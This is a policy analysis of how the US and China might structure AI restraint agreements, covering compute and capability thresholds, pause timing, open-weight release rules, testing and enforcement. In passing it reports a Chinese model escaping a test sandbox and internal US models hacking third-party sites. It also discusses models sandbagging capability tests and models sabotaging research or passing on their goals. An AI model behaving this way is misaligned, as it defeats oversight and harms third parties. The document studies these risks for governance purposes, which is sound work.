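A higher cap would make hidden chips less dangerous. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed it, which gives inspectors a reasonable chance of finding the cluster. But the follower in the worked case cannot reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days even with all 15,000 of its declared chips, so that cap restrains only the leader. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP restrains both, but the same 1,000 hidden chips could exceed it in twelve days.

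## Limits triggered by what a model can do

A FLOP cap limits capability only indirectly, and it becomes a worse proxy every year as algorithms improve. The alternative is a capability threshold, under which both sides promise to take the same action once one of their models passes an agreed test. For example, they might agree to stop improving any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The threshold would apply regardless of how many chips were used to train the model, where they were, or whether the developer distilled some of the skill from a rival's model.

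However, developers cannot reliably predict what a training run will produce, so they may not learn that a model is over the line until after they have built it. Frequent testing limits the overshoot. In the earlier example, each side gains one point a month. If the leader tests every two months, a model can get up to two points past the line before anyone notices, so the parties would have to set the line at least two points below the level they fear.

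### Who reaches the line first

Suppose the leader is at 6 points, the follower is at 0, and both agree to stop at 9. The leader reaches 9 in month 3 and the follower in month 9. If the pledge lasts a year, the leader stops for nine months and the follower for three. If it lapses after eight months, the leader has stopped for five months and the follower has never had to stop.

In general, if the leader reaches the line in month *t* of a pledge that ends in month *T*, it stops for *T* − *t* months. A follower *g* months behind stops for *T* − *t* − *g* months, or not at all if that number is negative. The two pauses never differ by more than *g* months. Under a ten-year pledge, the leader would stop for 117 months and the follower for 111, which is nearly equal. The difference in timing is therefore mainly a problem for short agreements, although the leader loses its lead even under a long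 one.

The wait could also be longer than six months. If the follower slows to half speed once the leader stops, because it has less to copy, it reaches the line in month 15. A one-year pledge would have expired by then, so it would never bind the follower.

The leader benefits from reaching the limit first because only it has a model that capable until the follower catches up, and its companies can sell access unless the pledge forbids it. But the follower also benefits from the leader's stop before giving anything up. China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A limit on such models would reduce that risk months before any Chinese developer had to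 stop.

Chinese companies may doubt that a capability threshold applies to them yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating. Mint's *AI race* quotes him saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to "also feel the risks". This is an awkward starting point for a shared threshold, since it suggests getting closer to the danger before deciding how seriously to take it.

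However, Chinese models have already shown some worrying behaviour. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Mint credits a similar finding to an American company, Frontier Security, so the two reports may describe the same test or separate ones. If the threshold were escaping a sandbox, both countries might already have crossed it, wherever they rank on a general index.

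### Changing the clock or the line

One remedy is to start each side's pause when that side reaches the threshold. If each must stop for twelve months after reaching 9 points, the leader stops from month 3 to month 15 and the follower from month 9 to month 21. Both lose a year, and the leader is six months ahead again once both have resumed.

But for the last six of those months, the leader can train models beyond the line while the follower must stay at it. If the line marks a real danger, Beijing could ask why the danger ends sooner for Americans. Washington could reply that each side needs a year to develop safeguards for models at that level. That reply is fair if the two sides work separately, but weaker if American companies have already published what they learned.

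The line could instead rise over time. If it starts at 9 points and rises by half a point a month, the leader reaches it in month 6 and then continues at half speed. The follower reaches it in month 18, drawing level with the leader. The leader never has to stop completely, but it eventually loses six months more progress than the follower, as it would under any shared ceiling that ends up limiting both. The next table compares the options after two years.

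| Rule, with the line first set at 9 points | Progress the leader loses, in months | Progress the follower loses, in months | Lead after two years, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fixed line, pledge lapses after 8 months | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed line, no expiry | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Each side stops for 12 months from its own crossing | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Line rises half a point a month | 9 | 3 | 0 |

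Only the separate clocks make the losses equal. They also preserve the American lead, so Washington will probably like them more than Beijing will. Another weakness of a rising line is that a dangerous model does not become safer with time, so the parties would need some reason to believe that safeguards will improve as fast as the line rises.

The follower could also take on a lighter duty earlier. Suppose any developer whose model passes 3 points must test it for dangerous skills and report the results to both governments. The follower reaches 3 points in month 3, just as the leader reaches 9 and stops. Both sides' main duties then begin in the same month, because the gap between the two thresholds equals the follower's lag.

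Reporting is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, so this does not equalise the losses. But it gives the leader six months of evidence about whether the follower is approaching the limit and whether its tests are credible. If the reports stop arriving, the leader can resume before the follower has caught up.

The planned incident channel could be a starting point. Triolo suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that technical staff at existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could run it. The Center for American Progress similarly wants an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. But companies report incidents after something has gone wrong, and they would need to report test results earlier, while there was still time to stop.

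### Research with older models

The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum age for the models that companies use in AI research. Its best guess is nine months from the end of training. The group worries that a very capable model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals instead of the ones people intended. The delay would postpone the use of such a model in research. It would also let the public use models before their developers could use them for research, which would give everyone else time to react.

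In the worked case, the leader's best permitted research assistant would be at −3 points, three months behind the follower's best model. The follower's best permitted assistant would be at −9. Each side's tools fall back nine months, so the leader's stay six months ahead.

The group's more complicated alternative is to cap the assistants' capability directly, using Epoch's index, and perhaps raise the cap over time. If the cap were equivalent to −3 points, the leader would still have to go back nine months, but the follower only three. The index cap sets the same ceiling for both sides, whereas an age limit works much like a proportional cut.

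The age limit could still equalise the tools, because a Chinese developer might use a nine-month-old American model, which would be six points better than the developer's own model of the same age. Resellers already offer Chinese customers access to Claude, so a government that wanted the rule to preserve an American lead in research tools would have to stop Chinese developers from using American models.

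How much progress each side gives up depends on how much AI speeds up research. In an invented example, current models make the leader's researchers 50 percent faster and the follower's 30 percent faster, while nine-month-old models make them 20 and 10 percent faster. Under the rule, the leader's progress slows by 20 percent and the follower's by about 15. Over a year, the leader loses 2.4 months of progress and the follower 1.8. If current models instead tripled the leader's speed and older ones doubled it, the leader would lose a third of its progress. The AI Futures Project thinks sceptics could accept the rule because anyone who expects AI to contribute little to research should expect the rule to slow progress only a little.

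The leader probably has more to lose, since it has the chips to run many more AI researchers. The rule might therefore appeal to Beijing, because it would weaken the process that Anthropic expects to compound an American advantage. But Chinese developers have similar ambitions. Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The longer a Chinese company expects to need such methods to catch up, the less willing it will be to give them up.

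Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

The auditors would also need to establish a model's age. Otherwise, a developer could train a model, secretly improve it for nine months, and present it as an old one. To prevent this, the developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of the weights when it finished training. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint, and the auditors could then start counting the model's age again from zero.

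### Longer gaps between releases

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a limit that outsiders could check more easily. Each developer would wait a minimum time between frontier releases. A frontier release is the first public release of a model above an agreed level of compute or capability, and minor updates would not count. Companies would first delay their next release by two weeks, then lengthen the wait by two weeks each time until it reached perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. They would use the extra time for safety tests and outside review, and could shorten the wait if someone broke the agreement.

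The post puts the current gap between releases at four to six weeks. A company that starts from a five-week gap would wait 7, 9, 11 and then 12 weeks, so it would release five models in the first year instead of ten. This would slow the public's access only slightly. If models improve steadily and the company always releases its best, the public's newest model is on average half a gap old, so lengthening the gap from five weeks to twelve raises its average age by about three and a half weeks.

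Development could continue at full speed inside the company. The leader would still have 100 units of compute, and could use each new model to build better ones while the public waits for it. In this respect the release rule does the opposite of the nine-month rule. The release rule might slow research indirectly if lower revenue leaves less money for chips, or if Chinese developers have to wait longer for American models to distill.

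The post argues that Chinese companies would lose little, since a delay of one or two weeks a quarter is small compared with their lag of three to six months. But that covers only the first steps, and on the post's own schedule the wait grows by six weeks after three releases. The post also expects the gap between the two countries to narrow. It would not narrow if both delayed by the same amount, but it would if only the leader's models were good enough to count as frontier releases. In the worked case, a follower six months behind could then release as often as it liked for half a year.

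(The post compares China's position to that of the Soviet Union, which it says was slightly behind in delivery systems when the missile talks began. By the 1972 freeze, however, the Soviet Union had more launchers.)

Release dates are at least public, so outside groups could check compliance without entering a laboratory. According to the post, companies could start without government help. Even this rule would require them to agree on a test for which models are capable enough to count.

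### Graded responses in place of one line

A few days after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed an alternative to a fixed line. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The newsletter AI Safety in China calls it one of the country's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks. Liu appears to be the arms-control specialist who wrote about talks between American and Chinese experts in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (Liu, 2024).

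Liu argues that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He wants a system in which the United States and China adjust their response as the risk changes, instead of abstract red lines. They would begin with a shared vocabulary, and would not have to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model weights. The South China Morning Post reported the proposal on 30 September, and the Korean journalist 최 summarised it in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

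Liu does want common criteria for judging when autonomous behaviour becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Other Chinese statements have avoided the idea of slowing or stopping. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but, as jacquesthibs notes, it did not call for slowing down. Liu works at a think tank, and neither government has adopted his proposal.

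The limit could instead be a series of steps. Suppose a developer must test and report at 3 points, tighten security at 6, slow to half speed at 9, and stop at 12. The leader, at 6, must test, report and tighten security at once, and the follower must start testing and reporting in month 3. The leader slows in month 3 and stops in month 9. The follower slows in month 9 and stops in month 15. The follower still reaches each step six months after the leader, but both have obligations after the first three months. The leader also gives up less at the first serious step than it would under a limit that required an immediate stop.

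However, the ladder needs a threshold at every step, and Liu's request for criteria on when to stop training is itself a request for one. Unlike with a fixed threshold, the parties could move these thresholds or disagree about whether the risk had risen. If both must approve each step, either can block it, and if each decides for itself, one may slow down while the other sees no reason to. A fixed threshold can be set at the wrong level, but it is easier to tell whether someone has crossed it.

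Sudden progress is a problem for both countries. An AI safety framework that China's internet regulator released in 2025 warned of an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, The Straits Times reports. Such a leap could carry a model past several thresholds before anyone had responded to the first. The two governments could agree that a large enough jump triggers an immediate stop.

Graded responses may suit incidents better than training, because officials can judge an incident's severity from what has happened, whereas a decision to stop training depends on a forecast. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that communication about an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff could handle most lesser incidents.

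Liu also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risk information, because many of their best models are closed. That would place the first burden on the country that is ahead. An expert quoted in AI Safety in China warns against broad definitions of risk: "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI". If the response can change whenever the risk seems to change, Beijing may fear that Washington will find a new risk whenever China catches up.

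The AI Futures Project would eventually go further than Liu and limit the risk itself. Several independent groups would estimate each company's risk, and a regulator would take a weighted average. In the project's example, the last stage of development would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation would cut this to about 40 percent, which would allow each of three companies a risk of roughly 1 percent per month. Over 18 months, that gives a total risk of about 42 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). But if the slowdown doubled the length of this stage, each company could run only about half that monthly risk for the same total.

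A risk limit rewards safeguards, because a company that makes its models safer is allowed to make them more capable. It would also let the United States build more capable models than China if assessors trusted American safeguards more, and such judgements are subjective. The group acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for favourable results and that a government could misuse the system. Both problems would probably be worse between two rival governments.

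### Agreeing on the test

Discovering everything a model can do is much harder than counting missiles and warheads, which have what Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* calls "detectable signatures". To decide when a limit applies, the parties could use a general index of capability or test for specific dangers.

The leading score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag is about 5 index points and a six-month lag 7.5. (The worked case uses different points, and its leader gains twelve a year.) If the index could be wrong by 2.5 points in either direction, a model's crossing date would be uncertain by two months either way, which is a large error in a dispute over six months. A general index may also miss the danger altogether, because two models with the same score can differ greatly in their ability to attack computer networks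 or help make a biological weapon.

Tests of specific skills come closer to measuring what governments fear, but the choice of test affects who stops first. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding, so a coding threshold would bind China sooner than one for a skill in which it is further behind. Each government would benefit most from a test on which its own models do badly. Stopping at a threshold for cyber attacks could also deprive a country of better defences, because a model that can find weaknesses in software can help repair them.

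A threshold gives developers, who usually want high scores, a reason to want low ones. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might make models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research, a practice known as sandbagging. In the worked case, hiding two points of a model's capability would give its developer two extra months before reaching the threshold. Sandbagging would be harder for a company that had just advertised the same model as the best in the world.

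The group suggests two ways to catch a model trained to underperform. Testers could train the model briefly on the tasks it seemed unable to do, since a hidden skill should reappear quickly. Automated auditors could also search the company's research for signs of such training. The group thinks these methods would probably work, but the first requires access to the weights, or at least permission to train the model, and the second requires access to the company's research. Testers can train an open-weight Chinese model themselves, but they need the company's help to train a closed American one. They lose that advantage if a Chinese company keeps a better version private.

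Even an honest low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. A model can do more with better instructions, extra time or access to software tools. For a fair comparison, both sides' models would need the same tools and a similar amount of compute during the test.

The United States and China are also likely to disagree over who writes the tests. When Amodei and other American executives called for slower development in September, China Daily compared their proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A test written by Americans would likely draw the same objection from China.

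The two countries have some common ground. CNA reports that China already relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Each government could therefore write half the questions, and every model could be tested on both halves. The AI Futures Project recommends keeping some tests private so that developers cannot prepare for them, but a government that helped write a test could pass the questions to its own companies. A third country could hold the questions instead, if both governments trusted it.

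Any fixed test also eventually stops being useful as models improve. Suppose scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising from 5 to 95 percent while Epoch's index rises by 30 points. If the index rises 15 points a year, the test is useful for two years. A six-month lag might appear as 68 percent against 32 in the middle of the curve, but as 99 against 97 near the top, where a few faulty questions could hide it.

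The two governments would therefore have to keep adding harder tests and deciding which score on each one matched the old threshold. They could agree on that score before either side reached the threshold, when neither knew exactly how its next model would perform. If they waited until the leading country was close, Washington would have a reason to choose a score that raised the threshold, while Beijing would have a reason to keep it the same.

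## Open-weight release and internal use

An agreement has to specify what a developer may no longer do with a model once a test shows that it has crossed an agreed threshold. Many proposals would restrict "release", but for a Chinese developer that often means publishing the weights, and for an American one it usually means selling access. An American company's researchers may use a new model before anyone outside can, and the company may never sell access to it. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would therefore constrain China more, while a limit on using unreleased models for AI research would constrain the United States more.

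### What China gains by publishing

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and at first only sold access to it. On 27 July it published the weights and a 47-page technical report, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's Kimi blog. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, too much for an ordinary computer, so Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* predicts that cloud providers and larger companies will be the first to offer K3 widely.

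Moonshot still earns money from the model. It charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Under the licence, a company that sells access to language models and has annual revenue above $20 million must also reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

Moonshot AI says it publishes open weights because they make AI easier to obtain and give users more control over their data, according to Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives a more commercial explanation, that Chinese companies have given up revenue in exchange for trust, brand recognition and users around the world.

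Publishing also suits a developer with few chips, because other companies that run the model supply their own. Global Times reports that K3 drew more visits than Moonshot had expected and that the company suspended new consumer subscriptions. In the worked case, a follower with 15 units of compute could reach far more users by publishing than by serving them all itself, while a leader with 100 units has less need of other companies' chips.

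The Chinese government has also made open models part of its diplomacy. According to Business Standard's *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, a day after the launch there of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China created and 29 countries joined. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said they should prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control".

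Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the two points belong together, though many people noticed only the first. His reason is that Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security while recognising that they can conflict. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them for open weights. If so, a foreign negotiator should not treat open publication as a fixed Chinese position, though Beijing would presumably want something in return for limiting it.

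### What each government restricts now

Trump and Xi left the status of open weights unsettled at their May summit, as the think tank ORF Middle East pointed out. Since then, American policy has restrained closed models more than open ones. In June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for models with advanced hacking skills. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order creates no mandatory licence. On 4 August officials told companies that they would not test open-weight models (CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*).

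Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes that exemption as covering American open models, while The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that it covers Chinese ones too. Both may be right, since Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* reports that the programme covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber skills, although open models could face review later if their capabilities jump. Hess reports that the White House has no plans to publish the framework.

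Washington has meanwhile held back several closed American models. The Center for American Progress reports that the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. On the day of the exemption, when Washington was restricting American companies' releases but not Chinese weights, five Democratic senators complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese alternatives seemed cheaper and easier to use.

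China has since moved towards controls on weights, though not yet in a way that stops companies from publishing them. In July officials discussed curbs on overseas access to the best Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the company also known as Zhipu (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to transfer abroad the weights or other core technology of a model that

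- took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train,
- has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold. The largest training run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. If training compute grows 4.2 times a year, Chinese developers would need about 13 months to reach it. But four Chinese models, including K3, already exceed 2 trillion parameters.

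Under its proposed export controls, China's commerce ministry would grant automatic licences for open-source releases and exempt technology that is already public, according to its answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, since the ministry counts only a transfer of the underlying technology as an export. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would require a licence.

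The licensing rules were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since 16 October. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts licences to use model weights abroad as such exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations for open release within six days, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

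The registration step is a light burden so far, but it gives Beijing notice of some releases before they happen. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could shut off the flow of models if it chose. An agreement to delay publication could use the same step.

### The same tests before any release

Both countries could require every model to pass the same tests before release, whether its developer sells access or publishes the weights. If testing took 30 days, developers in both countries would wait equally long. Outsiders could see when a company released a model, but they would need the test results to know whether the release complied with the requirement.

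If a model failed a test, an American company selling access to it could still limit access to a few trusted customers, add filters, or withdraw the model if a danger appeared later. A Chinese developer could do the same if it sold access, but not once it had published the weights, because users can remove safeguards from their own copies. Testers might reasonably set a higher safety standard for open-weight models. The tests would then be the same for both kinds of release, but the higher pass mark would apply mostly to Chinese developers.

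This rule also does not cover unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that internal models had hacked third-party sites. A test that applied only on release would have come too late to prevent those incidents. Such a test might satisfy a leader worried about foreign misuse of weights, but it would do little for a follower worried about accidents inside American laboratories.

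### A delay before publication

A rule could require developers to wait 90 days between first selling access to a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot waited eleven days with K3, but under this rule it would have had to wait until 14 October. The dates of first sale and weight release are both public, so anyone could check compliance without entering the company.

A delay on releasing weights would mostly burden the follower. In the worked case, suppose the leader uses each new model internally for three months before selling access, while the follower publishes at once. The leader has a model at 6 points but sells access only to one at 3, and the follower gives away a model at 0. Customers therefore see a three-month gap, which a three-month delay on weights would double to six. The follower could still sell access to its newest model if it had enough chips to serve everyone.

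The delay would also double the time available to prepare for misuse. If the leader's internal model acquires a dangerous skill today, customers can use it in three months, and anyone can download the follower's equivalent in six. Security teams therefore have three months to use the leader's model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can run a similar one without supervision, and the delay would give them six. But the leader could provide the same extra three months by giving those teams access as soon as it finishes the model, for example as trusted partners in the American programme. This would require nothing of the follower, and the leader should probably do it whether or not the follower agrees to wait.

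If a developer publishes weights too early, nobody can recall them. But the developer was going to publish them anyway, so defenders would lose at most three months of preparation from the breach.

Counting the 90 days from first access avoids crediting a developer with restraint when its model is only late, because the count starts late too. Zhipu's next flagship was already behind schedule in November, and new American limits on overseas computing could push it into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). VOA also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing.

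The parties would have to cover private transfers too. Otherwise, a developer could send the weights to hundreds of foreign customers under contract and claim that it had published nothing. Outsiders would struggle to detect those transfers, and Beijing would have no obligation to share its registrations with Washington.

### A ceiling for weights only

A ceiling would forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a certain capability but would not restrict closed models. If the limit were 6 points, the follower would reach it in month 6. By month 18, its best model would be at 18 points, but the best it could publish would still be at 6. Its open models would then be a year behind its closed ones, and the gap would grow by a month every month.

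Most leading American developers would lose little from the ceiling, though it would affect Meta and Nvidia, which publish open models. American businesses that run Chinese weights on their own computers would have to use older ones or pay for access. The ceiling would not slow AI development in either country, so the six-month lead would remain.

Outsiders could test any published model, so a breach would be fairly easy to prove, but the damage would be permanent. If one developer uploaded a model at 10 points, holding everyone else to 6 would do little to keep dangerous people from using that model's capabilities. A breach of the delay releases a model earlier than the agreement would have allowed, whereas a breach of the ceiling releases one that the agreement was supposed to keep from being published at all.

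### Pairing publication with internal use

The leader gives up much more if it also delays the use of new models in its own research, for instance under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. In return, the follower could accept the 90-day wait before publishing.

In the earlier invented example, the nine-month rule slowed the leader by 2.4 months of progress a year and the follower by 1.8. If only the leader accepts the rule, its lead falls from 6 months to 3.6 over a year. If both accept it, the lead falls to 5.4, and the follower loses both progress and some of the appeal of its published models. Beijing would presumably prefer that only the leader accept the rule, and Washington that both do. It is impossible to tell from these figures which is fairer, because nobody knows how many months of research progress a million foreign users are worth.

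A promise not to publish a model early is also easier to check than a promise not to use one internally. The United States would know the same day if a Chinese developer published early, but China could not see whether an American company was secretly using a new model. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance each month of detecting hidden use, they would take five months on average to catch it. At 0.2 months of extra progress per month, the leader would have gained a full month by then. It could stop using the model at once, but it would keep the methods it had discovered and any better models it had built.

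A follower that discovered such cheating could retaliate by publishing the weights it had been holding back. The threat might deter the leader, but carrying it out would give those models to criminals and terrorists, who threaten both countries. If the follower published early, the leader could respond by using its newest models in research again, which, unlike publication, can be reversed.

| Step | Who pays most | What outsiders can see | What remains after a breach |
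|---|---|---|---|
| Same tests before any release | Follower, if weights need a higher pass mark | Release dates, but results only if the parties share them | Access can end, but published weights remain |
| 90 days before publishing weights | Follower | Both dates, but few private transfers | Up to 90 days less preparation |
| Ceiling for weights only | Follower, more each month | Published models above the limit | A model that the rule was meant to keep closed |
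| Delays in internal use and publication | Leader in research, follower in users | Publication, but internal use only with inspectors | Early weights on one side, extra progress on the other |

### Safety or commercial advantage

Critics can object that any limit on open weights is really meant to protect American sales. The Straits Times reported that K3 undermined investors' confidence in the American lead, and a cheaper model that customers can run themselves threatens companies that sell access. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Xi raised a similar objection in his speech when he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry said that American threats to sanction Chinese AI companies had no factual or legal basis.

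American companies are divided. In a letter of 24 July, 25 companies urged Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models, arguing that open weights help cybersecurity research and let people run AI on their own equipment. The number of signatories soon grew to 50, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. OpenAI's signature is some evidence that not all sellers of closed models want open ones banned. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, backed the campaign, though his company profits when customers buy chips to run models themselves.

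The usual reply is that a limit can be confined to named dangers, leaving harmless models unrestricted however well they sell. The two governments have already named some of the same dangers. The American programme focuses on hacking skills. China's October draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and would require licences for some tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). CCTV's post before the September talks also raised the possibility of joint testing for capabilities that could cause serious harm.

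Whether K3 would be restricted depends on the criterion. It exceeds the 2-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft. But in a British test, its cyber skills were far behind those of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), so it might pass a test for dangerous hacking, though it might fail one for escaping sandboxes. Beijing would have good reason to suspect protectionism if an American proposal blocked K3 because it was large or popular, but that accusation would be much harder to sustain if the proposal's test allowed K3 and blocked a more dangerous American model.

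Beijing's own criteria have the same weakness. A top-ten ranking measures success against competitors, so a harmless model could be restricted because it is popular, and a dangerous one could drop out of the ranking as better models appeared. ChinaTalk describes the draft's controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. China has little basis to object that American limits mix safety with commerce, since its own limits also do this.

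After naming the danger, the two governments would still have to decide who judges whether a model poses it. The American order calls for a classified benchmark of cyber skills. If Washington used it to reject a Chinese model, Beijing could not check whether an American model with the same score had passed. Joint tests would solve this problem, but only if both governments also applied them to closed models.

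Even a rule that both sides considered honest would burden them unequally. If an American and a Chinese model both crossed a limit on hacking skills, the American company might continue to sell access with filters and monitoring. The Chinese developer could do the same, but it would lose the users who want to run the model themselves and would need more chips to serve the rest. The danger justifies stricter treatment of weights, because nobody can add a filter to a file someone else has already downloaded. But it is not a reason for China to bear the whole burden, and Beijing could reasonably ask that American companies delay internal use in return.

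## Which government can bind its developers, and who can check

Companies would have to carry out any agreement the two governments signed. If American companies agreed to delay internal use of their new models, Beijing would have to rely on a promise about what happens on private servers. Washington would face the same problem with any Chinese promise about training.

Judging a government's promise of AI restraint requires knowing whether it can order its developers to comply, whether it will, and whether the other side can verify that they did. Americans who expect China to cheat mostly doubt that Beijing would give the order and that the United States could verify compliance. Chinese critics who say that Washington indulges its companies question whether it can or will order them to comply.

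### What Washington can order

The US government can give an AI company orders at short notice. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

However, an order restricting foreign access to a model does not stop the company from using that model to build the next one, so the June order is good evidence that Washington can restrict sales but weak evidence that it can halt a training run.

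A company can also refuse its government's demands. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* recounts that on 23 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards to allow unrestricted military use. Anthropic refused to enable domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then barred it from all federal contracts, and Hegseth said he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for companies from adversary countries, such as Huawei. These are heavy penalties, but the government was using them to demand fewer safeguards. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that some Chinese commentators turned a familiar American complaint against the US, asking why anyone should trust American AI if the US government can force its way into it.

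The US government has mostly relied on companies agreeing to restraint when it has wanted it. Pre-release testing under Trump's order of 2 June is voluntary, and its framework remains unpublished. The Center for American Progress calls the result a "secret, de facto licensing system". A company that depends on export permission has a good reason to take part, but outsiders cannot tell what it has agreed to do.

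On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to an NDTV Profit report.

Companies can also rewrite their own policies. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy under which it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Such a policy is a poor basis for an agreement with a country that is behind, because the company's reason to pause weakens as its rivals catch up.

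State law is firmer. Illinois's SB0315, which takes effect in January 2027, requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But Republicans in Congress have already tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Werbach 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). Federal policy changes too, and Werbach notes that the government has rescinded the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which was meant to slow Chinese frontier development. Beijing could reasonably ask for a federal statute, since a promise that rests on an executive order may last only until the president who signed it leaves office.

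### What Beijing can order

Chinese law requires developers to register algorithms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, supervises the licensing assessments for chatbots. But these powers mainly cover services offered to the public. China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a security assessment and registration for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17). Article 2 exempts organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so the measures don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The American programme has a similar gap, because it begins when a developer plans to release a model.

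Where the rules do apply, companies obey quickly. China's new rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, after concerns about emotional dependence on AI companions (Yang, 2026, *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*). Ten days before the deadline, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were already withdrawing the custom agents users had built on their Doubao and Qwen chatbots.

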